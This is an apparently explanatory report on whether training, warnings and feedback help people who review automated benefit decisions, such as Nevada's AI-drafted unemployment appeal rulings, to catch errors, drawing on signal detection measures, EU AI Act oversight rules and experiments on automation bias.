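# Training and feedback for people who review automated decisions: do they catch more errors?

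## What reviewers of automated decisions are asked to do

In human review of automated decisions, a person checks what software has decided or recommended and can accept it, change it or return it. Public bodies that pay unemployment, disability and other benefits rely on reviewers to catch the software's mistakes, and often use training and quality control to make them better at it. To measure whether this works, researchers can compare the share of wrong decisions that reviewers flag (the detection rate) with and without the training, and weigh it against the share of correct decisions they flag by mistake (the false alarm rate).

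Here, a *reviewer* is someone who checks the output of software. An *adjudicator* is an official, judge or examining physician who decides or assesses a claim on the evidence. Most of the evidence on training in disability benefits comes from adjudicators who had no software recommendation to check, so applying it to reviewers needs justification.

### A ruling drafted by software

When Nevada refuses a worker unemployment benefits, the worker can appeal to a state employee called an appeals referee, who holds a hearing where both sides give evidence. Traditionally the referee also writes the decision from scratch. The Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation (DETR) is buying a system from Google that writes the first draft instead. According to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), the software takes in a transcript of the video hearing,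 compares it with relevant cases and with state and federal law, and recommends a decision. The referee then verifies the findings and the law behind them.

Officially, the referee may change any part of the document. Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* (2024) reports that a referee who agrees with the document signs and issues the decision. If the referee disagrees, they revise it, and DETR investigates the discrepancy. The agency's award entry, Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), gives referees "full authority and accountability" for every final decision. This authority matters a good deal to the claimant, because a lawyer at Nevada Legal Services told Gizmodo that a district court cannot substitute its own judgment for the referee's on questions of fact. If the software invents a fact and the referee signs the decision, a court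 may be unable to correct the error.

In tests on old appeals, the software sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and failed to gather information from all the documents, DETR's director told The Nevada Independent in March 2026, some weeks before the planned launch (*Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*). He said both faults were gone. The contract requires that state workers judge the software's decision correct nine times out of ten. That threshold applies to the software, not the referee. If ten drafts in a hundred are wrong, a referee who catches eight lets two wrong rulings through, while one who catches three lets seven through.

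Officials put the drafting at five minutes and the human review at 10 to 30 more, against anything from ten minutes to several hours for a ruling without the software. So on the simplest appeals the software saves nothing, and the gain has to come from the long, complicated ones, where the referee has most to check. (DETR's award entry claims cuts in turnaround of up to 75%, but it is a promotional document, and it describes the tool as though referees were already using it, the year before the launch.)

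Unlike many reviewers, the Nevada referee has the advantage of having sat through the hearing. A reviewer who gets only the file and the draft must rebuild the case from the documents or trust the draft.

### Before the decision, after a complaint, or on a sample

The referee's signature is an approval, so nothing takes effect until a person agrees. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supervises how EU institutions handle personal data. Its paper on human oversight, *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), treats checking at this stage as potentially the most consequential, because the reviewer can still stop a decision before it harms anyone. But an approver may see a long run of correct cases, and the EDPS warns that vigilance declines when errors are rare.

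Reconsideration starts with a complaint, in which the claimant points to what may be wrong and sometimes supplies new evidence. Claimants rarely complain about money they should not have received, so the official who reconsiders claims sees many disputed refusals and hardly any wrongful awards. The Nevada hearing is itself a reconsideration of an earlier decision, so the referee there does both jobs at once.

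Quality review checks a sample of decisions, which an agency may do to estimate accuracy, correct the sampled cases or inform the staff who decided them. The EDPS notes that the check usually comes after the decision has taken effect and doesn't protect claimants whose cases fall outside the sample. It recommends using samples that cover different groups of people, examining risky or low-confidence cases more closely, and passing the findings on to the system's developers and into operators' training.

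These jobs call for different skills, so a course that helps with one might do little for the other. An approver has to notice a problem nobody has mentioned, while an official reconsidering a decision mostly has to test an objection somebody has already made.

### Automation bias and its two errors

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated system's output, or its lack of output, instead of checking the evidence oneself. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka gave the standard definition in 1996, and researchers first studied the effect in cockpit crews. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, apply the idea and Mosier and Skitka's distinction between two kinds of mistake to government officials.

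A *commission error* happens when someone follows wrong automated advice. For example, the software recommends refusing a claim because the worker quit without good cause, but it cites a provision that does not apply to her, and the reviewer signs the refusal. An *omission error* happens when someone misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, software that checks for conflicts between declared income and payroll records finds none, and the reviewer misses a doctor's letter in the file that explains why the worker had to leave. Of Nevada's two test faults, the wrong law could have led to a commission error and the unread document to an omission error. Someone reviewing a drafted ruling has to check the text and also look for what it leaves out.

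Kazim and Tomlinson cite a 2012 review of 74 papers that found automation bias to be fairly robust across fields, but the studies came from areas such as aviation and healthcare. The first paper to test for it in public administration, by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, didn't find it. They ran three experiments in the Netherlands with 2,854 participants, who played school board members deciding whether to renew teachers' contracts. Each participant saw a written evaluation and a numeric prediction of the teacher's performance. Some believed an algorithm had produced the number, and others believed a person had. Participants didn't follow the algorithm more than the human expert in any of the experiments, and the civil servants in the third followed it less. The third experiment took place shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authorities had used an algorithm to pick out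 benefit claimants for scrutiny.

Kazim and Tomlinson think that the bias could still appear once officials grow used to AI and lose their initial scepticism, which seems right. The Dutch experiments also compared trust in a machine with trust in a person, whereas a benefit agency needs to know whether reviewers catch errors. A reviewer who follows bad advice equally from both would show no automation bias on that test but would still miss the error.

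### Training and feedback

Training for this work can cover AI in general (how such systems go wrong, what automation bias is), the particular system whose output the reviewer checks, or the benefit law and medicine needed to decide the claims. Courses often mix these subjects, but it helps to distinguish them, because a reviewer who understands automation bias but doesn't know the rules on good cause cannot tell that a draft applies the wrong rule.

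The EDPS's list of what training should contain mostly concerns the particular system under review. Operators should learn how the system works and what its limits are, see a sample of cases in which it failed, and know how to respond to common failures. They should know the procedures for approving and rejecting its output and the tools for taking back control. They also need to know the purpose of the review, including whether false positives or false negatives do more harm, and they need criteria for a good decision where the task has no clear right answer. The EDPS treats knowledge of the field separately, as something operators should have where the decisions require it. It gives the most specific support for showing operators a sample of failures, citing research in which direct exposure to failures during training reduced automation bias.

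Feedback is information about how the reviewer's own decisions turned out. *Outcome feedback* shows whether a decision was right, and *process feedback* shows which step or rule the reviewer got wrong. Either can come from quality review or appeals. Appeals are a poor source of feedback on their own because the result may arrive long after the decision and they cover only contested cases.

The agency can also plant *seeded cases*, cases with a known error, in the normal queue. The EDPS's model for this is Threat Image Projection, a technique from X-ray screening. The software inserts realistic but fictional threat items into the images at unpredictable intervals, and the screener learns immediately whether he or she caught them. The model is attractive, but some decisions don't have an answer as clear as whether a bag contains a weapon. Two competent physicians, for example, can disagree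 about how far a bad back limits someone's work.

### The path of a US disability claim

Much of the evidence on feedback comes from two American programmes in which people, not software, decide the claims. A worker who applies for Social Security disability benefits first gets a decision from an examiner at a state agency, who is usually advised by a medical or psychological consultant. If the examiner refuses the claim, the worker can ask for reconsideration by a different examiner, then a hearing before an administrative law judge, then review by the Social Security Administration's Appeals Council, and can finally sue in federal court. A veteran claims compensation from the Department of Veterans Affairs, where a rating official decides, often after a medical examination by a department or contract clinician. Since 2019 a dissatisfied veteran has been able to ask a more senior official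 to look at the same evidence again, file a supplemental claim with new evidence, or appeal to the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which has a quality review programme that checks its judges' decisions. The US Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims hears appeals from the Board. In both systems a higher body can *remand* a case, which means sending it back for a new decision. Remands are one of the main ways adjudicators learn that somebody thinks they made a mistake.

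### What the law requires of reviewers

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, detect anomalies and "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness is a weak requirement, because a reviewer can be aware of automation bias and still sign a wrong draft. *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*, a practitioners' guide from Compliance Kit, summarises the second paragraph of Article 26 as a duty on deployers to designate people with competence, training and authority.

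Neither duty applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 but did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

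The Omnibus also rewrote Article 4, the general rule on training staff in AI literacy, which already applies and covers AI systems of every kind. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff were literate in AI, but now they have to take measures that support AI literacy, without having to guarantee any specific level in any individual.

The General Data Protection Regulation, which the EU adopted in 2016, contains less about competence. Article 22 gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on them. If such a decision is allowed because of a contract or the person's consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. The article does not mention training. European data protection authorities added in their 2018 guidelines that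 the human reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 applies to federal agencies, so it does not cover Nevada's. Its minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, a category that can cover decisions on federal benefits, include adequate training and assessment for the people who operate the system. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making bases training requirements on the system's impact level. At the highest level, staff must take recurring courses, and the department must have a way to verify that they completed them.

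Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act don't set a share of errors that a reviewer must catch, or require anyone to measure it. Article 22 doesn't either. The American and Canadian texts do not appear to go further. An American agency could choose to assess its operators on cases with known errors, but it could presumably choose an easier assessment, and Canada's check concerns attendance. An agency could plausibly meet all of these requirements without knowing what share of wrong decisions its reviewers catch.

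### What people disagree about

Rules like these make sense if a trained person with the final say is a real safeguard, and agencies such as DETR talk as if that were settled. If they are right, the remaining work is to improve courses, give faster feedback and perhaps add some seeded cases.

Critics think that review fails for reasons that training cannot fix. Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, argued in 2022 that people are unable to do what human oversight policies require of them. The EDPS collects cases that support this view. From 2014 to 2019 Poland's employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Client advisers could override it, but they had excessive workloads and no clear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Australia's Robodebt scheme matched tax data against the income that welfare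 recipients had declared. Staff formally reviewed the debt notices, but performance targets rewarded volume.

Training on automation bias does not help an adviser whose manager has forbidden overrides. But the Polish advisers also had insufficient training, so we can't tell from their case what good training would have done, whether or not their managers allowed overrides.

The remaining position is that the result depends on identifiable conditions. The EDPS takes a version of this position, following 2024 work by Sarah Sterz and colleagues. It holds that the reviewer needs a means to intervene, access to the relevant information, the freedom to override, and intentions that fit the role. Training can supply some of the understanding and perhaps some of the intentions, but the rest depends on the people who design the software and run the office. If that is right, a training result from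 a laboratory or a veterans' board applies to a benefit office only to the extent that the office shares the conditions that produced it.

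## What counts as catching an error, and how it is measured

A reviewer can catch more errors by flagging more decisions, without getting better at the work. Someone who flags every decision catches every error but doesn't show which decisions are wrong. So a detection rate means little without the false alarm rate, which is the share of correct decisions that the reviewer flags.

Psychologists combine the two rates using signal detection theory. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI, and so does *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026). The theory separates two things that training can change: *sensitivity*, or how well the reviewer tells wrong decisions from right ones, and the *threshold*, or how much evidence of a mistake the reviewer needs before flagging a decision.

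### Sensitivity and threshold

Suppose every decision leaves the reviewer with some amount of doubt. Wrong decisions raise more doubt on average, but some look fine and some correct ones look odd. In the simplest version of the theory, the doubts about correct decisions form one bell curve and the doubts about wrong decisions form another of the same width. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses this definition. When d′ is zero, the reviewer is guessing.

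Nobody can observe the curves directly, but the two rates are enough to estimate the distance:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Half the curve lies below its centre, so z(50%) is 0. A tenth of it lies more than 1.28 standard deviations below the centre, so z(10%) is −1.28.

The threshold has its own formula:

c = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

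A reviewer with a positive c is reluctant to flag, and one with a negative c flags readily.

### A worked example

Suppose a benefits office uses software that makes 1,000 decisions, 100 of them wrong. The office gives two similar groups of reviewers different courses. One course teaches only suspicion, warning reviewers that the software makes mistakes and urging them to question it. The other teaches skill, meaning the benefit rules and the ways the software misapplies them.

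| | Wrong decisions flagged (of 100) | Correct decisions flagged (of 900) | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 50 (50%) | 90 (10%) | 1.28 |
| After the suspicion course | 70 (70%) | 270 (30%) | 1.05 |
| After the skill course | 70 (70%) | 90 (10%) | 1.81 |

An office that counted only the errors caught would rate the courses equally, since both raise the count from 50 to 70. But the suspicion course also adds 180 false alarms, nine for each additional error caught. It moves c from 0.64 to 0 and makes the reviewer slightly worse at telling wrong decisions from correct ones. If sensitivity had stayed at 1.28, the reviewer could have reached a 70% detection rate with about 200 false alarms instead of 270.

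Whether nine false alarms are acceptable for one caught error depends on what happens after the reviewer flags a decision. If a colleague then checks it, a false alarm uses some staff time, while a missed error may cost a claimant months of income, so the suspicion course could be worthwhile. But if the reviewer reverses every decision she flags, then before training she would leave 50 errors in place and create 90 new ones. That makes 140 errors, compared with 100 if she had signed everything. After the skill course, the total would still be 120. When errors are rare, even a fairly good reviewer can do harm if nobody checks her flags.

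The formula for d′ assumes two bell curves of equal width. Researchers who doubt this assumption can ask reviewers how sure they are instead of asking for a yes or no. They can then compute the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots detection against false alarms at every possible threshold. This measure needs no assumption about the shape of the distributions, as *Rejecting conspiracies doesn't necessarily mean that you're smart* points out. An area of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect discrimination.

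### Real courses that moved the threshold

Some real training also mostly teaches suspicion. Bad News is an online game meant to help people recognise fake news. According to *Re-examining the bad news game*, a meta-analysis by Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found that in all but two cases the game made players more likely to call headlines false but no better at telling false from true. Research on lie detection is more mixed, but *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection* cites studies in which suspicious people judged lies more accurately and truths less accurately.

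A trial closer to benefits work had a similar result. Harries, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and enhancing risk thresholds in the detection of elder financial abuse*, asked 154 students of medicine, social work and related professions to judge written cases of possible abuse without software. Partway through, about half the students received online training on how experts weigh the evidence. Their detection rate rose from 67% to 85%, while the untrained group stayed at 69%. But the trained group's false alarm rate rose from 41% to 44%, while the untrained group's fell from 44% to 33%. On a sensitivity scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect), the trained students went from 0.71 to 0.76 and the others from 0.70 to 0.75. The training therefore seems to have changed the students' threshold for identifying abuse, with almost no effect on their sensitivity. Harries and colleagues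 consider the trade-off worthwhile because professionals miss so much abuse, which is reasonable but depends on how one weighs missed abuse against false alarms.

Training can also improve skill. In *Statistical feature training improves fingerprint-matching accuracy in novices and professional fingerprint examiners*, both groups matched prints more accurately after training on the statistics of fingerprint features.

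The design of the software can also move the threshold. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 members of the public decided whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Three of the five versions of the task showed a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Participants who saw these recommendations needed less evidence to say that the theme was present than people working without AI. Overall accuracy did not differ between the versions, so an office that tracked only overall accuracy would have missed this shift. A version with tools for exploring the evidence, but no recommendation, had no significant effect on the threshold. Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity but the same threshold as everyone else. Because participants were looking for a theme rather than for software errors, the direction of the shift may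 not carry over to reviewers.

### Detection against a reference standard

All of these measures need a *reference standard*, the answer that researchers treat as correct when they score a judgment. A word puzzle has a known answer, but for a benefit claim researchers often have to use expert opinion. People's judgments can move closer to those of the experts without people getting better at telling cases apart.

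Harries, Unsworth and colleagues (2018), in *A randomised controlled trial to test the effectiveness of decision training*, trained occupational therapy students to judge whether older or disabled people were fit to drive. The students worked from written cases, again without software, and the reference standard was the average recommendation of 45 experienced assessors on a four-point scale. Before training, the students were more lenient than the experts by 0.33 points on average. Afterwards the gap was −0.02, while the untrained group's gap hadn't changed. By that measure the course worked very well, but the area under the curve was 0.81 for trained students and 0.80 for untrained ones, which was not a statistically significant difference. The average gap had closed partly because many students were now stricter than the experts, which offset the leniency of others.

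Experts' answers can also be an odd standard for scoring reviewers. In the financial abuse trial, 33 professionals rated how certain they were that each case involved abuse, and the researchers counted a case as abuse if its average rating was above 73.4 out of 100. A case with an average rating of 70 would therefore count as "no abuse", and a student who flagged it would be scored as raising a false alarm. This may be tolerable for comparing two groups of students, but the resulting rates are not estimates of how much real abuse anyone would catch.

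Some decisions may have no independent correct answer. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that only another legal procedure can assess the outcome of a legal procedure. They also discuss a hiring system whose provider considers it unfair if women's selection rate falls below 80% of men's. The system invites three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. An overseer who applies the provider's standard should flag this, but one who applies EU discrimination law may not, because the law relies more on context than on a fixed ratio. Someone therefore has to choose the standard before the overseer can be scored.

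Competent officials will agree on many benefit errors, such as when the software misreads a payslip or applies a repealed rule. The lack of a reference standard is mainly a problem for judgments of degree, which are common in disability claims.

### Agreement between raters

When there is no reference standard, researchers often ask several people to rate the same claimants and compare the ratings. *The reproducibility of psychiatric evaluations of work disability* (Kunz, von Allmen and colleagues, 2019) uses two measures for this. Both start by splitting the variance in the ratings into differences between claimants, differences between raters (some are stricter than others), and an unexplained residual.

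The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) measures inter-rater reliability, which is how far differences between ratings reflect differences between claimants:

ICC = claimant variance ÷ (claimant variance + rater variance + residual variance)

The standard error of measurement (SEM) measures how far ratings of the same claimant spread, in the units of the scale:

SEM = √(rater variance + residual variance)

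Kunz and colleagues give the variances below as illustrations for ratings of work capacity from 0 to 100%. The SEM follows from the formula.

| Claimant variance | Rater variance | Residual variance | ICC | SEM (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 100 | 500 | 0.45 | 24.5 |
| 250 | 50 | 250 | 0.45 | 17.3 |
| 500 | 25 | 75 | 0.83 | 10.0 |

The raters in the middle row agree more closely than those in the top row, but they also see the claimants as more alike, so they are no better at distinguishing someone who can work from someone who can't. The Swiss psychiatrists in the study showed roughly this pattern. Their agreement was higher after more intensive training, but their reliability stayed about the same. Even an SEM of 10 points leaves a lot of room for disagreement, since two raters' scores for the same claimant should be within about 28 points of each other (2.77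 times the SEM) 95% of the time.

Neither measure shows whether the ratings are correct. If a course taught every rater to write 50% for every claimant, the SEM would fall to zero. Similarly, two reviewers who sign every draft agree perfectly but catch no errors.

Some experiments report how often people agree with the AI, which has a similar weakness. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of people who received AI advice. They point out that how often people agree with the AI or switch to its answer doesn't show whether they rejected wrong advice and kept right advice. In 20 of the studies, participants made their own decision before seeing the AI's. A reviewer who opens a finished draft has no first answer to compare it with, so even a well-measured result from those experiments may not apply to this kind of review.

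### Adherence to a guideline

Agencies can easily measure whether reviewers follow a prescribed procedure, but compliance can rise without reviewers catching more errors. For example, a guideline might require reviewers to open the medical file and write a sentence explaining why the draft is right. After a course, compliance could rise from 60% to 95% while reviewers only glance at the file, paste in the same sentence each time, and miss as many errors as before.

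In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) describe the same risk for auditors who use a checklist to assess compliance with the EU's AI Act. The alternative is to test whether overseers detect erroneous outputs. This takes expertise and money, they concede, and the results may not transfer from one setting to another.

Adherence is a better measure when researchers have already shown that the step catches errors. For example, if comparing the draft with the original payslip reliably exposes wrong income figures, it makes sense to count how often reviewers make that comparison.

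### Results on appeal

The rate of reversals or remands can fall because decisions have improved, but also because fewer claimants have lawyers or the higher body has become more deferential. Reviewers can also lower it by approving every doubtful claim, since claimants rarely contest an award. The appeal figures would then improve while the reviewers let more wrongful payments through.

A course on writing reasons may also help rulings survive appeal, even if reviewers catch no more factual mistakes than before. Better reasons still have some value, because a claimant is entitled to an explanation, but writing them is different from catching errors.

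### Decisions that are hard to score

Suppose software proposes a 20% disability rating for a veteran's bad back. Most rating officials would choose 40%, but the evidence supports either. A reviewer who signs has missed an error if the reference standard is the majority view, but has acted correctly if the standard is any rating a competent official could have reached. Under that wider standard, a flag would be a false alarm. The wider standard seems better for scoring individual reviewers, because training based on the majority view teaches them to flag anything unusual. However, software that always chose the lowest defensible rating would never make an error by the wider standard, yet it would underpay veterans as a group. A reviewer who sees one file at a time cannot detect that, so the agency has to look for it across many cases.

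A draft can also reach the correct result for faulty reasons. For example, it might correctly refuse benefits to a worker who quit without good cause, but invent a conversation with her manager. An agency that cares only about correct payments would count the reviewer as right to approve the draft. But the worker has to contest a finding about something that never happened, and the same fault could produce a wrong refusal in another case. It therefore makes sense to score the result and the reasons separately. Raees and Papangelis describe work by Morrison and colleagues that makes a similar distinction for AI advice, between a wrong prediction and a wrong explanation of a right one. An agency that publishes an accuracy rate, as the Board of Veterans' Appeals does, has to decide which defects count as errors.

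A wrong denial is an error even if nobody appeals it, but the appeal figures don't count it. In the invented example, the untrained reviewer missed 50 wrong decisions. If all 50 were denials and ten claimants appealed and won, the appeal record would show ten errors in 1,000 decisions. The office couldn't calculate the detection rate from its flags either, because it wouldn't know the total number of wrong decisions.

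To measure what share of errors a reviewer catches, someone has to decide a random sample of cases again, including those the reviewer signed off on. This takes a lot of work when errors are rare. If 10% of decisions are wrong, a sample of 200 contains about 20 errors. A detection rate of 50% measured on 20 errors has a margin of roughly plus or minus 22 percentage points, which is too wide to distinguish a reviewer who catches half from one who catches 70%. With 100 seeded cases, in which errors have been planted, the margin shrinks to about 10 points and the answers are known in advance. But seeded cases measure detection only of the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.

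## Warnings, general AI courses and professional experience

An agency's cheapest option is to warn its reviewers that the software makes mistakes. It can also send them on a general AI course, or pick reviewers with long experience in the subject. A warning or a course gives reviewers a reason to check, but they may need to know the subject to recognise a wrong answer.

The 2012 review by Kate Goddard and colleagues, which Kazim and Tomlinson cite, listed training users and emphasizing their accountability among the possible remedies for automation bias. The review predates language models that can write fluent arguments for wrong answers. Later experiments have tested some of these remedies separately, with weaker results than the review might lead readers to hope for.

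### A warning before the task

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) report three experiments at the University of Deusto in Spain in which people played clinicians diagnosing an invented disease. Each participant saw 60 images of tissue and decided whether the patient was ill by judging whether most of the cells were dark or light. In the AI-assisted groups, a recommendation appeared above each image. The researchers scripted the recommendations to be right for 50 images and wrong for the other ten, which all had the same mix of colours. Participants then classified 25 more images without the AI.

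Each of the 175 students in the first experiment read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. In the second, 198 people recruited online read either a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes or no warning. The third repeated this with 243 people and added a group who read the warning but had no AI.

| Experiment and group | Errors where the AI was wrong | Errors where the AI was right | Errors on the first kind of image once the AI was off |
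| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 2% | 7% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 1% | 13% |
| 1: no information | 29% | 1% | 19% |
| 2: warned | 17% | 2% | 14% |
| 2: not warned | 30% | 1% | 28% |
| 3: warned | 32% | 1% | 15% |
| 3: not warned | 35% | 1% | 24% |
| 3: warned, no AI at any point | 4% | 3% | 6% |

(Some of these figures are averages of the more detailed rates that Vicente and Matute report.)

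In the first two experiments, the warnings seem to have improved sensitivity. If they had only made people readier to reject the AI's advice, false alarms should have risen to about 4% in the first experiment and 3% in the second, but they stayed below 2%. This is weak evidence because the rates are so close to zero. An improvement is plausible, though. The task was so easy that anyone who looked at the cells could usually get it right, so a warning that made people look would help.

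The warning from the second experiment had less encouraging results in the third. Warned participants followed the wrong advice almost as often as unwarned ones, and the small difference was not statistically significant. So neither sensitivity nor the threshold changed detectably while the AI was on. In the two experiments combined, the warning cut the error rate on images with wrong advice from about 32% to 24%, compared with 4% for people who never had the AI. Over all 60 images in the third experiment, warned participants with AI support made about twice as many errors as people working without it.

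Vicente and Matute argue that the warning at least protected people after the AI was switched off. At that stage, unwarned participants made significantly more errors than the group that had never used the AI, while warned participants did not. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so the protection is less certain than the comparison with the third group suggests. Vicente and Matute also recommend stating a system's error rate instead of its accuracy, although the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ significantly in the first experiment.

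People can evidently know roughly how often a system fails and still follow it when it is wrong. The AI was wrong 16.7% of the time. In the first experiment, the students who had read nothing about accuracy estimated 22% on average, which was closer than either informed group's estimate, yet they followed its wrong advice most often. In the third, 81% of unwarned participants said they had noticed errors.

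Warnings can also reduce people's trust in a system that deserves it. Vicente and Matute cite a 2024 experiment by Gaba and colleagues in which participants trusted a fair model less after reading that it might be biased.

### Telling people they are responsible

In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) compared a warning about errors with a reminder of responsibility. Participants used a dashboard with AI recommendations to choose among job applicants. Some first read general information about the system, some read that it could make errors, and some read that they were responsible for the decision. Participants who had read about errors checked the applicants' details more thoroughly and rated their own decisions more highly. Those who had read about their responsibility did not, which surprised the researchers.

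Participants who checked more also tended to choose more suitable applicants. But careful people may both check more and choose better, so this correlation doesn't establish that the warning itself improved the choices. Vicente and Matute count the experiment among those where information about errors did not clearly protect people from bad advice. Thoroughness of checking and suitability of the chosen applicants also don't separate sensitivity from threshold.

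The result on responsibility is relevant to agencies such as Nevada's, which stresses that its referees are accountable for every ruling. A statement about responsibility seems to have little effect by itself, though reading one in an experiment is much weaker than knowing that a supervisor will examine your mistakes.

### Physicians with 20 hours of AI training

A course can go into far more detail than a warning. The 2025 preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of AI literacy training. The training covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically, which is roughly what a general AI course for reviewers would cover.

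The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half had access to the unmodified recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six. Assessors then scored each physician's reasoning without knowing which group the physician was in.

Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physician's first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the flawed-advice group. These averages include the three cases where both groups had sound advice. If the errors did no harm in those cases, the loss on the three flawed cases was about twice what the averages suggest. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70%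 of the participants consulted ChatGPT at all.

So physicians with 20 hours of training still did worse when given bad advice. The trial can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. Untrained physicians might also have lost 14 points, or they might have lost 30. The trial also doesn't separate sensitivity from threshold, because its scores measure the quality of the diagnosis, not how often physicians rejected wrong and right recommendations.

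The same gap appears in a related trial with 60 physicians, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*. The registry entry, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), lists at least ten hours of training as a requirement for all participants. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot for students at an earlier stage that combined a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations with a chatbot exercise, and notes that research on automation bias in such training remains limited. Measuring the effect of a general course would require randomly assigning some reviewers to take it, leaving others untrained, and giving both groups the same mixture of right and wrong advice.

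A later trial found that cues about an AI model's accuracy helped physicians who already had AI training. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 of them six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating from three other language models, shown with a coloured traffic light. Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 points higher, although the confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9.

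Because the physicians saw the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, the trial can't separate their effects. Unlike a general warning, the traffic light points to particular cases, so some of the gain may have come from the other models' ability to spot errors, with no change in the physicians' own. The physicians' overall scores again don't show whether their sensitivity or their threshold changed. For an agency, such a signal would help only where the other models detect the mistake. If they make the same mistake, a green light could make the reviewer less careful.

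### Sceptics and the checking of extracted figures

Benefit software often has to pull a figure out of a document, such as a monthly wage from a payslip. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people check this kind of work, using greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Its 2,784 participants in the United States each saw ten tables. Each table came with a value presented as extracted by an AI, which the participant had to accept or mark as wrong. The researchers had written the values themselves, copying the kinds of error that language models had made on the same task.

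The researchers varied three things at random. The first three values each participant saw were either all correct or all wrong, some participants had to type in the correct value whenever they flagged an error, and some could win a bonus for accuracy. The results cover the last seven tables, where four values were wrong and three were correct.

The bonus made no meaningful difference, and participants who started with three wrong values were no better at catching later ones. But they had to notice those early errors themselves, so we can infer little from this about training in which an instructor shows people a system's actual failures. Having to type in the correct value made people flag less, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% without the requirement, and the fuller statistical analysis found no difference. The requirement seems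 mostly to have raised how sure people had to be before they flagged a value. This may matter in Nevada, where a referee who disagrees with the draft has to revise it.

Participants' attitudes to AI and automation were the strongest predictor of their performance, ahead of age, sex and ethnicity. Beck and colleagues had measured these attitudes a week earlier for 1,230 of the participants. Sceptics missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall than people who liked AI.

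The experiment doesn't establish that reviewers should learn to be sceptical. Sceptics also flagged more correct values, so at least part of their advantage was a lower threshold for flagging. Their higher accuracy doesn't prove that they were better at telling wrong values from correct ones, because four of the seven values were wrong, so someone who flagged everything would score 57% and someone who accepted everything 43%. In an office where one decision in ten is wrong, the same readiness to flag would mostly produce false alarms. The researchers also measured attitudes without trying to change them, and people who dislike AI may differ in other ways from people whom a course has made suspicious of it.

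Detection also depended on the type of error. Participants caught 82% of the values with a wrong digit and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught 31% of the errors that required applying the rules on which emissions count, even though they had seen these rules in a tutorial and at the bottom of every screen. One table contained a correct value that only 21% of participants accepted. Recognising it as correct required knowing the difference between two ways of accounting for purchased electricity.

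On these items people both missed errors and rejected a correct answer, which suggests they had trouble telling correct answers from incorrect ones. A warning could at best make them flag more values, because it wouldn't tell them which ones broke the rules. Nobody did the task without AI suggestions, so the experiment can't show how much automation bias contributed to the mistakes and how much the difficulty of the rules did. Either way, a reviewer deciding whether a worker had good cause to quit has a task more like the 31% problem than like spotting the wrong digit.

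### Experience in the subject

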